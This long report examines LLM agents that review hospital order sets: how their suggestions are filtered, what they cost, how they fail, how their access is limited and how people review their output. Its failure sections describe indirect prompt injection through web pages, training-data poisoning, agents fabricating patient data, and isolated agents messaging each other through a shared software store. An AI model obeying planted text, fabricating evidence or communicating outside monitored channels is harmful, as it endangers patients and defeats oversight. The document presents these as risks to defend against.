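*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + 0.05*s*))

Here *s* is the judge's score and *a* is a constant fitted to the data. A ten-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of usefulness by about 1.65. The filter keeps any suggestion with at least a 0.11 probability of being useful, so it discards only those that look quite unlikely to help.

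| | Suggestions | Useful | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 639 | 122 | 19% |
| Kept | 453 | About 112 | 25% |
| Discarded | 186 | About 10 | 5% |

The filter removed 186 suggestions (29%) and kept 92% of the useful ones. Removing the same number at random would have lost about 36 useful suggestions instead of 10. But a reviewer would still reject three out of every four suggestions that got through.

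According to the article, the group fitted the formula to the 639 suggestions and tested it on the same 639, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The effect here is probably small, because the judge's examples came from different order sets and a formula with one input can't change how the judge ranked the suggestions. But a cutoff chosen because it kept 92% of the useful suggestions in this batch might keep only 85% in the next. The article explains the choice of cutoff in a supplement, and a hospital that wants to copy the filter should check there whether the group held back any suggestions for testing.

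The choice of physician is a bigger concern. The physician who evaluated the 639 suggestions had also supplied some of the ratings used as the judge's examples. The judge may therefore have learned this physician's preferences, which a pharmacist at another hospital may not share. A reviewer could supply new examples quickly, rating 96 suggestions in a little over three hours at two minutes each.

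The filter also predicts usefulness without accounting for how much harm a problem could do. If one of the ten lost suggestions concerned a dangerous omission, losing it could matter more than all the time saved. A hospital could exempt some subjects from the filter, such as blood thinners and insulin, so that a person sees every suggestion about them.

### What it would take to review 1,496 order sets

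If the rest of Vanderbilt's collection resembled the 62 sets in the second evaluation, one pass through it would produce roughly the following. The figure of two minutes per suggestion is an assumption.

- Suggestions: 1,496 × 639 ÷ 62 = about **15,400**
- Useful suggestions: 1,496 × 122 ÷ 62 = about **2,900**
- Model costs: 1,496 × $0.29 to 1,496 × $0.58 = about **$430 to $870**
- Reading every suggestion: 15,400 × 2 ÷ 60 = about **510 hours**
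- Reading only what the filter keeps: 10,900 × 2 ÷ 60 = about **365 hours**

Reviewers' time would account for nearly all of the cost. If it costs $100 an hour, reading everything would cost about $51,000, roughly 60 to 120 times as much as running the agents. A model that cost five times more but doubled the share of useful suggestions would therefore be well worth the extra money.

The filter would save reviewers about 150 hours but discard about 240 useful suggestions. A reviewer would find around seven useful suggestions an hour among those the filter keeps and fewer than two an hour among those it discards. It makes sense to read the kept suggestions first, then decide whether the discarded ones are worth the time.

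Many suggestions would probably take longer than two minutes. The question about sodium bicarbonate could easily take half an hour and a phone call to the dialysis unit. At an average of five minutes, reading everything would take almost 1,300 hours.

Acting on the results could take much longer, 2,900 hours if each of the 2,900 useful suggestions needed just one hour from pharmacists, committee members and analysts combined. A hospital whose order-set changes already take five months would add thousands of requests to the queue, so it should probably run the agents on a few dozen order sets at a time.

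Other hospitals have smaller collections. In a press release carried by Healthcare Dive (2025), Phrase Health, which sells software for managing decision support, reported that its customers manage over 700 order sets. By the same arithmetic, 700 sets would produce about 7,200 suggestions, which would take about 240 hours to read.

All of this assumes that the remaining order sets resemble those in the study, which Liu and colleagues caution may not be representative. Rarely used sets get less attention, so they may contain more errors, which would raise the share of useful suggestions. They may also cover unusual procedures that the agents' sources barely mention, which would lower that share.

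### What the group did not measure

The 510 hours work out at about 21 minutes per order set, which a pharmacist could spend reading the order set itself. Liu's group argues that experts can spot a wrong item in a long list but have far more trouble working out what is missing, which is a good reason to expect the agents to help. But nobody gave a pharmacist the same order sets and the same amount of time, so the study can't show that the agents save work or find more problems.

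The group also didn't systematically count the problems the agents missed, so the only evidence on this comes from the planted errors. A hospital therefore can't assume an order set is correct just because the agents have reviewed it, and it shouldn't postpone the set's regular review for that reason.

Liu and colleagues could easily have added a comparison with a single agent. They could have given GPT-4o the same nine order sets with one good set of instructions, and had the same physicians rate the results without knowing which system had produced them. They name this comparison as a subject for future research.

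The study produced suggestions and ratings but no data on prescribing or patients. Liu's group reports filing the ticket for apixaban but not whether the hospital approved the change. All the work took place at one academic medical center. The use of Epic should make the system easier to install elsewhere, as the group points out, but the physicians' judgments reflect how Vanderbilt works.

### Other attempts to write and revise order sets

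A search in December 2026 found no second evaluation published by Vanderbilt. Liu was still presenting the system in April 2026, when a talk announced in Stony Brook Medicine's *LLMs for Clinical Decision Support and Patient Messaging* (2026) described it as a "scalable approach" to keeping order sets up to date.

A related study, supervised by one of the same researchers, compared a language model with other sources of ideas. Evans (2024), in *Data Driven Order Set Design in Pediatric Appendicitis*, set out to build two new order sets for children having their appendix removed, one for before the operation and one for after. ChatGPT, clinical guidelines, expert opinion and the past orders of 2,077 patients yielded 221 recommended orders, which pediatric surgery staff then rated.

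ChatGPT scored lowest on both relevance and usefulness. The staff judged 53.1% of its orders relevant, compared with 100% of those drawn from past orders. Its average usefulness score was 4.11 out of 5, while guidelines had the highest, 4.50. The perfect score for past orders is unsurprising, since surgeons at the raters' hospital already ordered those items. ChatGPT's usefulness score is high compared with the Vanderbilt agents' results, perhaps because a new order set still needs the obvious orders that a mature one already has.

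The appendicitis order sets went into use, so this is one of the few language-model projects with any results from patients. The average time from the surgeon's consultation to the first antibiotics fell from 3.00 hours to 2.16, and the share of patients given oral antibiotics before going home fell from 36.3% to 24.3%. The improvement can't be credited to ChatGPT, because Evans compared patients before and after the change without a separate comparison group, and the order sets combined all four sources.

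A different risk in revising existing text is that the model may drop something. *Beyond GPT-4* (Nelson and Wright, 2026) discusses a British study in which Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 20 guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read. Three pharmacists checked the results, and at least one found missing information in 30 of 153 subsections (20%) and a changed meaning in 18 (12%). For 65% of the problems, only one of the three pharmacists noticed the error.

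This last figure matters for Vanderbilt's second evaluation because a single physician read everything. Judging whether a suggestion is useful is easier than noticing a missing sentence, but some of the 122 suggestions the physician approved may contain mistakes that a second reader would have caught. The British results are also a reason for caution about letting agents draft a whole revised order set, because a reviewer can see a bad addition on the screen but may not notice that a line has been removed.

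Nelson and Wright argue that such results become outdated quickly. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the British system used it both to edit the text and to check the edits. Newer systems can give those jobs to different models and use ordinary software to confirm drug names, units and values. Nelson and Wright, who both work at Vanderbilt, list maintaining decision support as a promising use that needs its own studies with current models. They are probably right that a 2026 model would drop fewer sentences. It is unclear whether it would also produce a larger share of useful order-set suggestions. Repeating the Vanderbilt evaluation with a new model would take a few dollars and some days of physicians' time.

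The closest thing to a successor is a commercial language-model tool for order sets. Phrase Health and the health system BSW Health demonstrated it in May 2026, according to the conference program for AMIA's *CI39* (2026). The tool links outside medical knowledge to the hospital's own order sets, then looks for differences such as missing items and inconsistencies. Phrase Health had already announced a partnership to bring UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference, into its software, according to Healthcare Dive. Using a maintained reference could avoid some of the weaknesses of Vanderbilt's collection, which includes a 2019 handbook and 90 guideline summaries.

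Two health systems had piloted the tool by then, and the presenters cited this as evidence that it was feasible. They gave no accuracy figures in the program. A hospital considering the tool should ask how many of its suggestions reviewers at those two systems accepted, how long they took to check each one, and how many known errors the tool missed.

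## How these systems go wrong

Errors can enter an order-set review at any stage, starting with the instructions the hospital writes for the agents. The table lists the main failures in roughly the order they arise. Nobody has measured how often each one happens in order-set reviews, so most of the evidence comes from other medical uses of language models, and one case involved no AI.

| Failure | Warning sign | Main safeguard |
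|---|---|---|
| A goal that competes with patients' interests | Suggestions keep favoring one product or the cheapest option | Give the agents clinical goals only, and let people work out the costs |
| Evidence that is old, retracted or about other patients | The source's date or patients don't fit the order set | Check dates and retractions automatically, and show the patient group beside each suggestion |
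| A tampered source | One source contradicts all the others | Use a closed list of sources and automatic dose limits |
| An invented or misread source | The cited passage doesn't contain the proposed dose | Require an exact quotation that software can look up |
| Advice that doesn't suit the hospital | Reviewers keep rejecting suggestions for the same reason | Supply the local drug list and notes on each ward |
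| An omission | None in the agents' output, though clinicians may keep ordering an item separately | Have a pharmacist read some order sets independently |
| A conflict with another order set | Duplicate-drug and dose alerts rise after a change | Check together the order sets that clinicians use together |

### A goal that competes with patients' interests

An agent told to save clicks might propose pre-ticking the blood thinner that most surgeons choose after a knee replacement. A patient who needs a different drug would then get the wrong one if the surgeon overlooked the tick. An agent told to lower costs might propose replacing apixaban with warfarin, which comes in cheap tablets but requires regular blood tests. Either suggestion could come with a respectable medical rationale, so a reviewer who reads suggestions one at a time may not notice that each agent's suggestions favor its assigned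 goal.

Commercial goals can distort clinical decision support even without AI. Practice Fusion gave its EHR to medical practices for free and earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. In the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), the company admitted seeking payment from an opioid manufacturer for an alert meant to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which act for longer than ordinary opioids and carry a greater risk of overdose.

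Practice Fusion and the manufacturer had first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they built a pain alert instead. The manufacturer agreed to pay $959,700, and its marketing staff helped design the alert. Practice Fusion calculated that the manufacturer would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent. A summary of an early design call defined success as "increased prescriptions" for the manufacturer's drugs. The contract still promised that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of the manufacturer's products.

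The alert prompted clinicians to record a pain score, complete a longer pain questionnaire with some patients, and then choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, "on equal footing" with physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers. A new federal guideline recommended trying other treatments first and starting any opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs. Employees of both companies read the guideline while developing the alert but did not follow it. They took the other treatments on the menu from a journal article that warned it was not a guide to treating chronic pain.

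The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison can't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because clinicians who treat more pain would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. But Practice Fusion accepted in the agreed facts that the alert led to additional prescriptions. The company kept the alert in use for more than two years after its own data from late 2016 showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have been harder to treat, but a team whose goal was pain relief would have had reason to stop and investigate.

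In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in a settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil part also covered 13 other sponsored alert arrangements, and the claims about those remain allegations. The company had to hire an independent organization to approve any future sponsored alert before release.

A reviewer who checked the opioid menu line by line would have found only real treatments. The menu was biased because it listed them as equals, left out the guideline, and offered extended-release opioids for patients with less than severe pain. Order-set agents could produce a similar bias without any bribe if a vendor chooses their sources or a finance department writes their instructions. The hospital should ask who pays for a vendor's content, and the order set's clinical owner should write the agents'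 goal.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a software layer that puts clinical outcomes ahead of administrative costs when agents' goals conflict. Leaving cost out of the agents' instructions is simpler, since a person can price their suggestions afterward. A hospital that wants agents to consider cost can run them on the same order sets with and without that goal and compare the suggestions.

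### Old, retracted or misapplied evidence

A guideline and its replacement often use nearly the same words, so a search that matches text by meaning may return the old one. The agent cannot tell from the old text that a newer version exists. Whoever adds a new guideline to the collection should therefore remove the one it replaces, and software can flag any source above a certain age.

The same kind of search can also return evidence about the wrong patients. Apixaban is usually given for 35 days after a hip replacement but 12 days after a knee replacement, and passages about the two operations look very similar. An agent that retrieves the hip passage could propose 23 extra days of a blood thinner for every knee patient. Each suggestion should show which patients its source covers, next to the title of the order set, to make this error easier to catch.

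Retracted research is harder to notice because a retracted article reads just as it did before the journal withdrew it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. They asked each tool five questions about each article: two on its topic, one requesting a summary, one on whether the journal had retracted it, and one on why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for scientific research did not answer all five correctly for any article.

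The topic questions are closest to what an order-set agent does, because they do not mention a retraction. The answers to these questions included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases, depending on the tool.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a similar test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question, so a better search may find more retracted work unless something else screens it out.

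Newer models may be better at recognizing retracted articles, but a hospital doesn't need to depend on them for this. Ordinary software can check every cited article against the Retraction Watch database, a public list of retractions. It should check again just before approval, because a journal may retract an article after the agents have saved a copy. If a journal retracts an article after release, the hospital should review every order set that relied on it.

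### Tampered sources

A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and it can mistake one for the other. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a model treats input as instructions instead of data. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions where the model will later find them. A web page about a drug could contain a hidden instruction to recommend that drug. Vanderbilt's agents searched the web and downloaded full articles, so a similar system would need protection for both searches and downloads.

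*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in 216 simulated conversations with patients. In half of them, the researchers secretly added misleading context or fabricated evidence to the patient's message. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of these 108 conversations and in 4 of the other 108. In a smaller test in October 2025, three leading models of the time recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

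These attacks changed the user's message, which probably gives an attacker more influence than one bad page among several good ones. Reviewers would also immediately reject thalidomide for a pregnant patient, but they might miss a slightly excessive dose of a blood thinner, especially if a convincing fake guideline supported it.

Attackers can also put false medical text into a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. A hospital therefore can't use such scores to rule out this kind of tampering.

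For comparison, 0.001% of Vanderbilt's reference collection is about 516 words, or roughly one page. A false page in a reference collection does no harm until a search returns it, but then the agent reads it directly. A hospital can control its reference collection but usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

The agents should search only sources that a librarian or pharmacist has approved, and software should remove any text that a human reader would not see. Changes to high-risk drugs should require a second, independent source. Software can also check every proposed dose against a drug database, which protects against false text from any source. Alber's group built a broader filter that compared a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but almost one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

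### Invented and misread sources

Agents can also introduce errors when their sources are sound. In Liu and colleagues' OpenManus tests, every version of the system made up patient replies or test results in more than 95% of the simulated consultations. In the version with medical instructions and more use of tools, a filter stopped 80% of these fabrications in one set of cases and 85% in the other. The rest still affected about a third of the consultations.

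The study's headline figure, that safeguards filtered 89.9% of fabrications, also includes the effect of better instructions. Diagnoses were about as accurate in consultations with fabrications as in the others, so the fabrications may have done little harm there. Order-set agents don't interview patients, but they may fill a gap in the evidence with a fabricated citation.

Invented studies can also reach the published literature. *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026) withdraws a review of small language models for health-care agents because 25 of its 35 studies matched no identifiable publication. The notice does not say whether AI produced the entries. Before the retraction, an agent's citation of this review would have passed a check that the article existed, so agents' suggestions should cite the original study or guideline instead of another article's description of it.

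A misread source is probably harder to detect than an invented one. Suppose that in a trial, every knee-replacement patient takes a blood thinner stronger than aspirin for five days, then half switch to aspirin and do just as well as the rest. An agent that overlooks the first five days might propose aspirin from the first day after surgery. The article exists and supports aspirin, but only after five days on the stronger drug.

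Each suggestion should include an exact quotation from its source. Software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source and contains the proposed dose and duration. It can't confirm that the agent interpreted the passage correctly, so the reviewer also needs the surrounding text. If the agents find no source for a suggestion, they should label it unsupported.

### Advice that doesn't suit the hospital

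Agents can give advice that is correct in general but wrong for a particular ward. The baseline blood tests that Vanderbilt's agents proposed for psychiatric admissions may be an example. Agents may also suggest a drug that is not on the hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it stocks. Software can catch this before a reviewer sees the suggestion, but the agents need the hospital's own list, because a national drug database shows only which products are on the market.

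The EHR's settings can cause subtler problems. Suppose the agents correctly advise giving the first dose of apixaban 12 to 24 hours after surgery, but the order set can only start it at 9:00 the next morning. A patient who leaves surgery at 20:00 gets the dose after 13 hours, while one who leaves at 8:00 waits 25 hours. The analyst would have to build a start time that depends on when the operation ended, or the surgeon would have to set it for each patient.

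Liu and colleagues report that physicians at Vanderbilt had trouble rating suggestions for highly specific situations, so a reviewer who works on the ward may notice problems that a general reviewer would miss. Reviewers should record why they reject a suggestion, and the hospital should add those reasons to the agents' notes on the order set. Otherwise the agents may propose the same unwanted test at every review.

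### Problems the agents never mention

If the agents overlook a missing drug or an outdated dose, they make no suggestion about it, so the reviewer has nothing to reject. The acceptance rate doesn't count these omissions, so a system that makes one good suggestion and misses nine serious problems would have a perfect acceptance rate.

Most severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not have altered the right answer, and every model did worse on the variants. An order-set agent might likewise flag a missing drug in one run but not in another because the orders came in a different sequence.

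Hospitals can make omissions less likely by having the agents give a verdict on every line instead of listing only what they would change. The agents should also work through a fixed list of needs for each type of order set, such as pain relief and clot prevention after surgery. Running the review again with the lines in a different order may find more problems. If the second run finds many new problems, both runs probably missed others.

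To estimate how many problems remain, a pharmacist can read a sample of order sets without seeing the agents' results. Suppose the agents find 15 real problems in the sample, the pharmacist finds 12, and 9 are on both lists.

- Estimated total: 15 × 12 ÷ 9 = 20
- Found by the agents, the pharmacist or both: 15 + 12 − 9 = 18
- Missed by both: 20 − 18 = **about 2**

The estimate holds only if the problems the agents miss are no harder for the pharmacist to find than the ones they catch. If the agents and the pharmacist tend to overlook the same problems, the true number is higher than the estimate. The estimate is also unreliable with numbers this small, so a hospital should have the pharmacist read as many order sets as is practical.

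### Conflicts between order sets

Agents that review one order set at a time can make a change that is safe in that set but dangerous in combination with another. For example, they might add 1,000 mg of acetaminophen every six hours to a set for acute pain, which comes to 4,000 mg a day, the usual limit for adults. A surgical set for the same patient might contain a combined opioid tablet with 325 mg of acetaminophen, also every six hours. A patient given both would receive 5,300 mg a day, enough to endanger the liver over time.

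The EHR may warn a clinician when order sets conflict, but clinicians override so many alerts that the hospital shouldn't rely on these warnings. It is better to look for conflicts before releasing a change. Vanderbilt's 1,496 order sets form more than 1.1 million pairs, too many for people to check, but EHR records show which sets clinicians use for the same patients. Software can combine those sets, add up the daily dose of each ingredient, and look for duplicate drugs and tests.

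This check finds only conflicts that someone has written a rule for. A pharmacist should also read the most common combinations of order sets in full, including the instructions to nurses. One set may call for the patient to walk on the first evening, while another requires bed rest until morning.

### Limiting what the agents can reach

Access limits can stop a bad suggestion from reaching patients without approval, though they don't improve the suggestion itself. The limits should be set on each agent's account, because an agent may ignore a written rule if it misreads its instructions or encounters hidden ones.

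| Agent's job | May read | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | Approved journals and guideline sites | A holding folder |
| Reviewing order sets | Screened documents from the folder, the formulary and an exported copy of the order sets | The list of suggestions |
| Drafting changes | Suggestions that a reviewer has accepted | A separate test copy of the EHR |

None of these agents needs to read patients' charts. If order counts would help, an analyst can export totals without names. Even read-only access to charts would be risky for an agent that can search the web, because the agent might include a patient's details in a search query.

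The test copy should use invented patients and have no connection that can send orders to the real pharmacy. When the drafting agent finishes, a person moves the approved change to the live EHR from an account that no agent can use.

Each agent also needs its own credentials. If several share a password, staff can't tell from the records which one made a change, and every agent has all the account's permissions. Staff can't shut one agent out without interrupting the rest.

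Prakash and colleagues warn that agents may keep their permissions after the original job has ended. They recommend a register that names the person responsible for each agent, and a process that cancels an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. In their simulations, the full set of controls reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no controls. But they assumed the probabilities behind those results, so the figures are not evidence of what would happen in a hospital.

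The hospital should also keep every message between agents, every document they retrieve and every request they send to a tool. If a knee-replacement suggestion contains the hip-replacement duration, the hospital can use these records to check whether the search returned the wrong passage or a later agent misread the right one. In *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) propose similar records for hospital agents and no direct internet access for critical parts of the system. The agents should not be able to edit the records.

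A hospital also needs to verify that agents can communicate only through the channels it records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged messages without permission through a shared software store.

Before the first review, security staff should use each agent's credentials to try to open the live EHR, visit an unapproved website, and leave a file that another agent could find outside the recorded channels. If any attempt succeeds, they should close the gap before giving the agents any work. They should repeat the test whenever the hospital adds a tool or changes the network.

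## Review and approval by people

Limits on access stop agents from changing an order set by themselves, but people still have to decide which suggestions to adopt. No one person in a hospital knows enough to judge every part of a change, so several people have to review it.

### Who should look at a change

*Hospital undertakes review of preprinted MD orders* reports that a team at St. Francis Hospital in Milwaukee found many preprinted orders that had not gone through all the departments they involved, such as pharmacy, nursing and the laboratory. Each of these departments can catch problems the others would miss.

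| Reviewer | Can judge | May overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | Which patients the set is for, and why a line is there | What happens after the doctor signs |
| Pharmacist | Doses, interactions and stock | How the operation or ward works |
| Nurse | Whether staff can carry out the order as written | The evidence for the drug |
| EHR builder | Duplicate copies, shared blocks and what the software can do | Whether the change is good medicine |
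| Committee | Effects on other departments and hospital policy | One wrong number on a long agenda |

Pharmacists check prescriptions from many doctors, so they see the mistakes that a default is already causing. In the English hospitals that Pontefract and colleagues studied, both pharmacists and physicians could name drugs, such as statins, for which people often accepted the wrong proposed order.

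A nurse might notice that an order for "2.5 to 5 mg" of oxycodone lacks instructions for choosing the dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) advises against dose ranges without objective criteria, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Guidelines for Standard Order Sets* (2010).

The EHR builder knows where else a line appears. The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter describes an effort to remove dangerous abbreviations from hospital software. When a few kept reappearing, staff traced them to order sets. Builders also know which proposals the software can't handle. Shared Health's *Provincial Clinical Order Set Development and Approval*, a guideline from Manitoba, Canada, warns that an order set's content may not translate well into an electronic format.

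A multidisciplinary committee can ask who else will use the order set. For example, one committee designing an order set for hospitalized smokers worried about adding bupropion because some of those patients would also be withdrawing from alcohol. Bupropion helps people stop smoking, but both the drug and alcohol withdrawal can cause seizures.

Some changes need fewer reviewers than others. Houston Methodist's *Order Set Submission Checklist* (2024) always requires approval from physicians and nursing. It also requires approval from pharmacy if the set includes drugs, and from quality or regulatory groups for areas such as sepsis and stroke, where the hospital reports on its quality of care.

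The order of review also matters with agents, because most of their suggestions may be worthless. If five people each read 100 suggestions, the total is 500 readings. If a pharmacist reads them first and passes only the 19 useful ones (the Vanderbilt rate) to the other four, the total falls to 100 + 19 × 4 = 176. The pharmacist will sometimes reject a good suggestion, so the clinical owner should occasionally read a sample of the rejected ones.

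### What a suggestion must contain

Vanderbilt's agents proposed adding apixaban "as an alternative anticoagulant option", which gave reviewers enough to start a discussion but too little to approve. A complete proposal might look like this, with invented usage figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact old text | No apixaban line. The set lists aspirin, enoxaparin and warfarin, all unticked |
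| Exact new text | Apixaban 2.5 mg by mouth twice daily for 12 days, first dose 12 to 24 hours after surgery, unticked |
| Source passage | The sentences on knee replacement from the drug's official labeling, with their date and the surrounding paragraph |
| Patients affected | Adults who have just had a knee replaced, except those who are bleeding |
| Yearly use | Clinicians used the set 900 times and ordered apixaban separately 210 times |
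| Conflicts | The admission set includes enoxaparin, so a patient could receive two blood thinners |
| Case against | Many of these patients have spinal anesthesia, and a blood thinner can cause bleeding around the spine |

Reviewers have to see how often the order set is used each year next to the type of change. Adding apixaban as an unticked option would mostly affect the 210 patients whose doctors already want the drug, while ticking it by default would order it for all 900 unless someone removed it.

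Ordinary software should fill in the old text, yearly use and known conflicts, because a model might copy them wrongly. Houston Methodist asks people requesting a change to submit a copy of the current order set annotated with their proposal. In its checklist, it also asks whether a similar order set already exists and whether a clinician could save a personal version instead. The second question would screen out many changes that suit only one surgeon.

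The case against the change is the hardest item to get right. An agent that has just argued for apixaban will probably raise weak objections to it. A fresh model call could receive only the order set, the proposed change and the source, and be told to find the most serious reason to reject the change. It should be allowed to report that it found no good reason, because reviewers will soon learn to skip this item if it is full of invented objections.

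### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

A good proposal can also make a wrong change more convincing. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases.

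The physicians who saw unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These results cover six cases, and both groups saw sound advice in three of them. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the other three, it lowered them there by about 28 points.

The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It still suggests that bad advice can mislead trained clinicians, even when they are free to ignore it.

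Explanations may not help reviewers much in catching an AI's errors. In an experiment published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians judged why patients in written cases were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased image-reading model (not a language model) lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. Source passages may do better, because a quoted guideline is easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, but a hospital shouldn't assume that displaying them is enough.

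Order-set reviewers have more time to check than these clinicians did, and the reviewers at Vanderbilt had plenty of practice rejecting suggestions. The danger of careless approval may grow as the agents improve. If 95% of suggestions are right, a reviewer will approve an average of 19 good ones before seeing a bad one, and may have stopped checking closely by then.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The Vanderbilt study tested none of the four remedies below, so the comparison rests mainly on reasoning.

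The most direct safeguard is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the agents' proposal. The screen could show a pharmacist the apixaban line with the dose and duration blank, ask what they should be, and then reveal the proposal. If the answers differed, both the pharmacist and the agents would check the source. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for doses and durations of dangerous drugs. It works less well for omissions, because asking "Should this set include apixaban?" reveals the suggestion.

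A hospital can also test reviewers' attention by planting a few suggestions known to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. The measurement is rough unless there are many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Software must automatically withdraw every planted error before anyone can implement it, or the test could harm a patient.

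A second reviewer helps if the two work separately. In the British study of rewritten medicine guidelines, only one of three pharmacists noticed 65% of the problems that any of them found. Suppose the pharmacists worked independently and all the problems were equally easy to see. An individual detection rate of about 32% would then produce that pattern:

- Found by exactly one of three: 3 × 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.44
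- Found by at least one of three: 1 − 0.68³ = 0.69
- Share of found problems that only one noticed: 0.44 ÷ 0.69 = **about 65%**
- Found by at least one of two: 1 − 0.68² = **about 54%**

On these assumptions, adding a second pharmacist raises the share of problems caught from about a third to just over half. The true rates could be quite different, since some of the disagreement was probably about what counted as a problem. But the calculation shows why two signatures don't guarantee that a change is safe. The benefit will probably be smaller if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the change. Two reviewers are expensive, so hospitals should reserve double review for changes involving drugs such as blood thinners, insulin, opioids and chemotherapy.

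The fourth remedy, a cap on daily volume, requires the fewest resources. A pharmacist who reviews suggestions for an hour a day, at five minutes each, can read 12. At that pace, one person would need more than three and a half years to review the suggestions that Vanderbilt's filter would keep across its whole collection. The cap therefore has to limit what the agents produce. If it limits only what people read, the backlog will grow and pressure reviewers to hurry.

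A hospital could start with the cap, plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them, and add blind judgments and second reviewers for high-risk drugs. If reviewers miss many of the planted errors, that is a reason to lower the cap or simplify the proposals before blaming the reviewers.

### A working model from City of Hope

Bosserman and colleagues describe in unusual detail a formal program that City of Hope set up to oversee its cancer-treatment orders. The program does not use agents, but its structure would suit one that did.

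A core team of a part-time medical director, a clinical pharmacist and a part-time manager runs the program. Teams for individual diseases, such as lung cancer and myeloma, work under it. A faculty physician leads each disease team, with a pharmacist and a nurse who specialize in the disease, and staff from other sites may attend. The disease teams usually meet monthly to decide which orders to build, supply the clinical content, and check the finished build. The pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which also meets monthly, gives final approval.

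A separate governance committee meets every three months to set rules for all the teams, such as what every treatment order must include. The organization settled on 47 standard anti-nausea regimens to replace the more than 157 that had accumulated.

Bosserman and colleagues also estimated the staff time that each kind of work takes.

| Work on one cancer protocol | Pharmacist | EHR builder |
|---|---|---|
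| Regular review | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Requested update | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| New protocol | 4 hours | 6.5 hours |

The 750 reviews, 200 updates and 220 new protocols a year come to about 2,680 pharmacist hours and 3,730 builder hours. City of Hope estimated the cost of this upkeep at $1.1 million a year. Agents that halved the pharmacists' time on regular reviews would save 750 hours, or about 12% of the combined hours. To save much more, they would also have to help with building.

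A central committee that can't keep up with demand can push clinicians to prescribe outside its order sets. Clinicians and pharmacists had themselves built or modified about 21% of the protocols they ordered, because the system lacked what they needed. One pharmacist built the same myeloma regimen ten times in a few months, for ten patients. These improvised orders sometimes lacked standard parts such as emergency drugs.

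City of Hope ranked 326 missing protocols by how often clinicians would use them. It expected to need 36 at least once every four weeks, and 126 rarely or never. But Bosserman and colleagues warn against ignoring rare treatments, because clinicians may not remember their special doses and precautions. A hospital deciding where to run agents first should consider both how often people use an order set and how dangerous its drugs are.

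A hospital adapting this model could send each disease team a short, ranked list of suggestions before its monthly meeting. The governance committee would approve the agents' instructions, sources and drug lists, and any later changes to them. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, argue that when agents keep adapting without oversight, they become harder to reproduce and it becomes harder to hold anyone accountable for them. If the agents learn from reviewers' rejections, someone should also approve the resulting updates.

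City of Hope's article describes a design and a budget but gives no results for patients. The governance committee first met in November 2024, only four months before the article appeared.

ISMP's advice fits this model. According to HealthExec's *ISMP releases Guidelines for Standard Order Sets*, no more than two years should pass between approvals, so "biannual" review means every two years, though some sets need it more often. ISMP also advises hospitals to remove the old version and tell regular users about significant changes. ISMP's *Guidelines for Standard Order Sets* (2010) recommends going through a checklist before approving any set. Agents and software could check some items on the checklist in advance, such as whether each drug has a stated reason for use and whether the heading names the intended patients.

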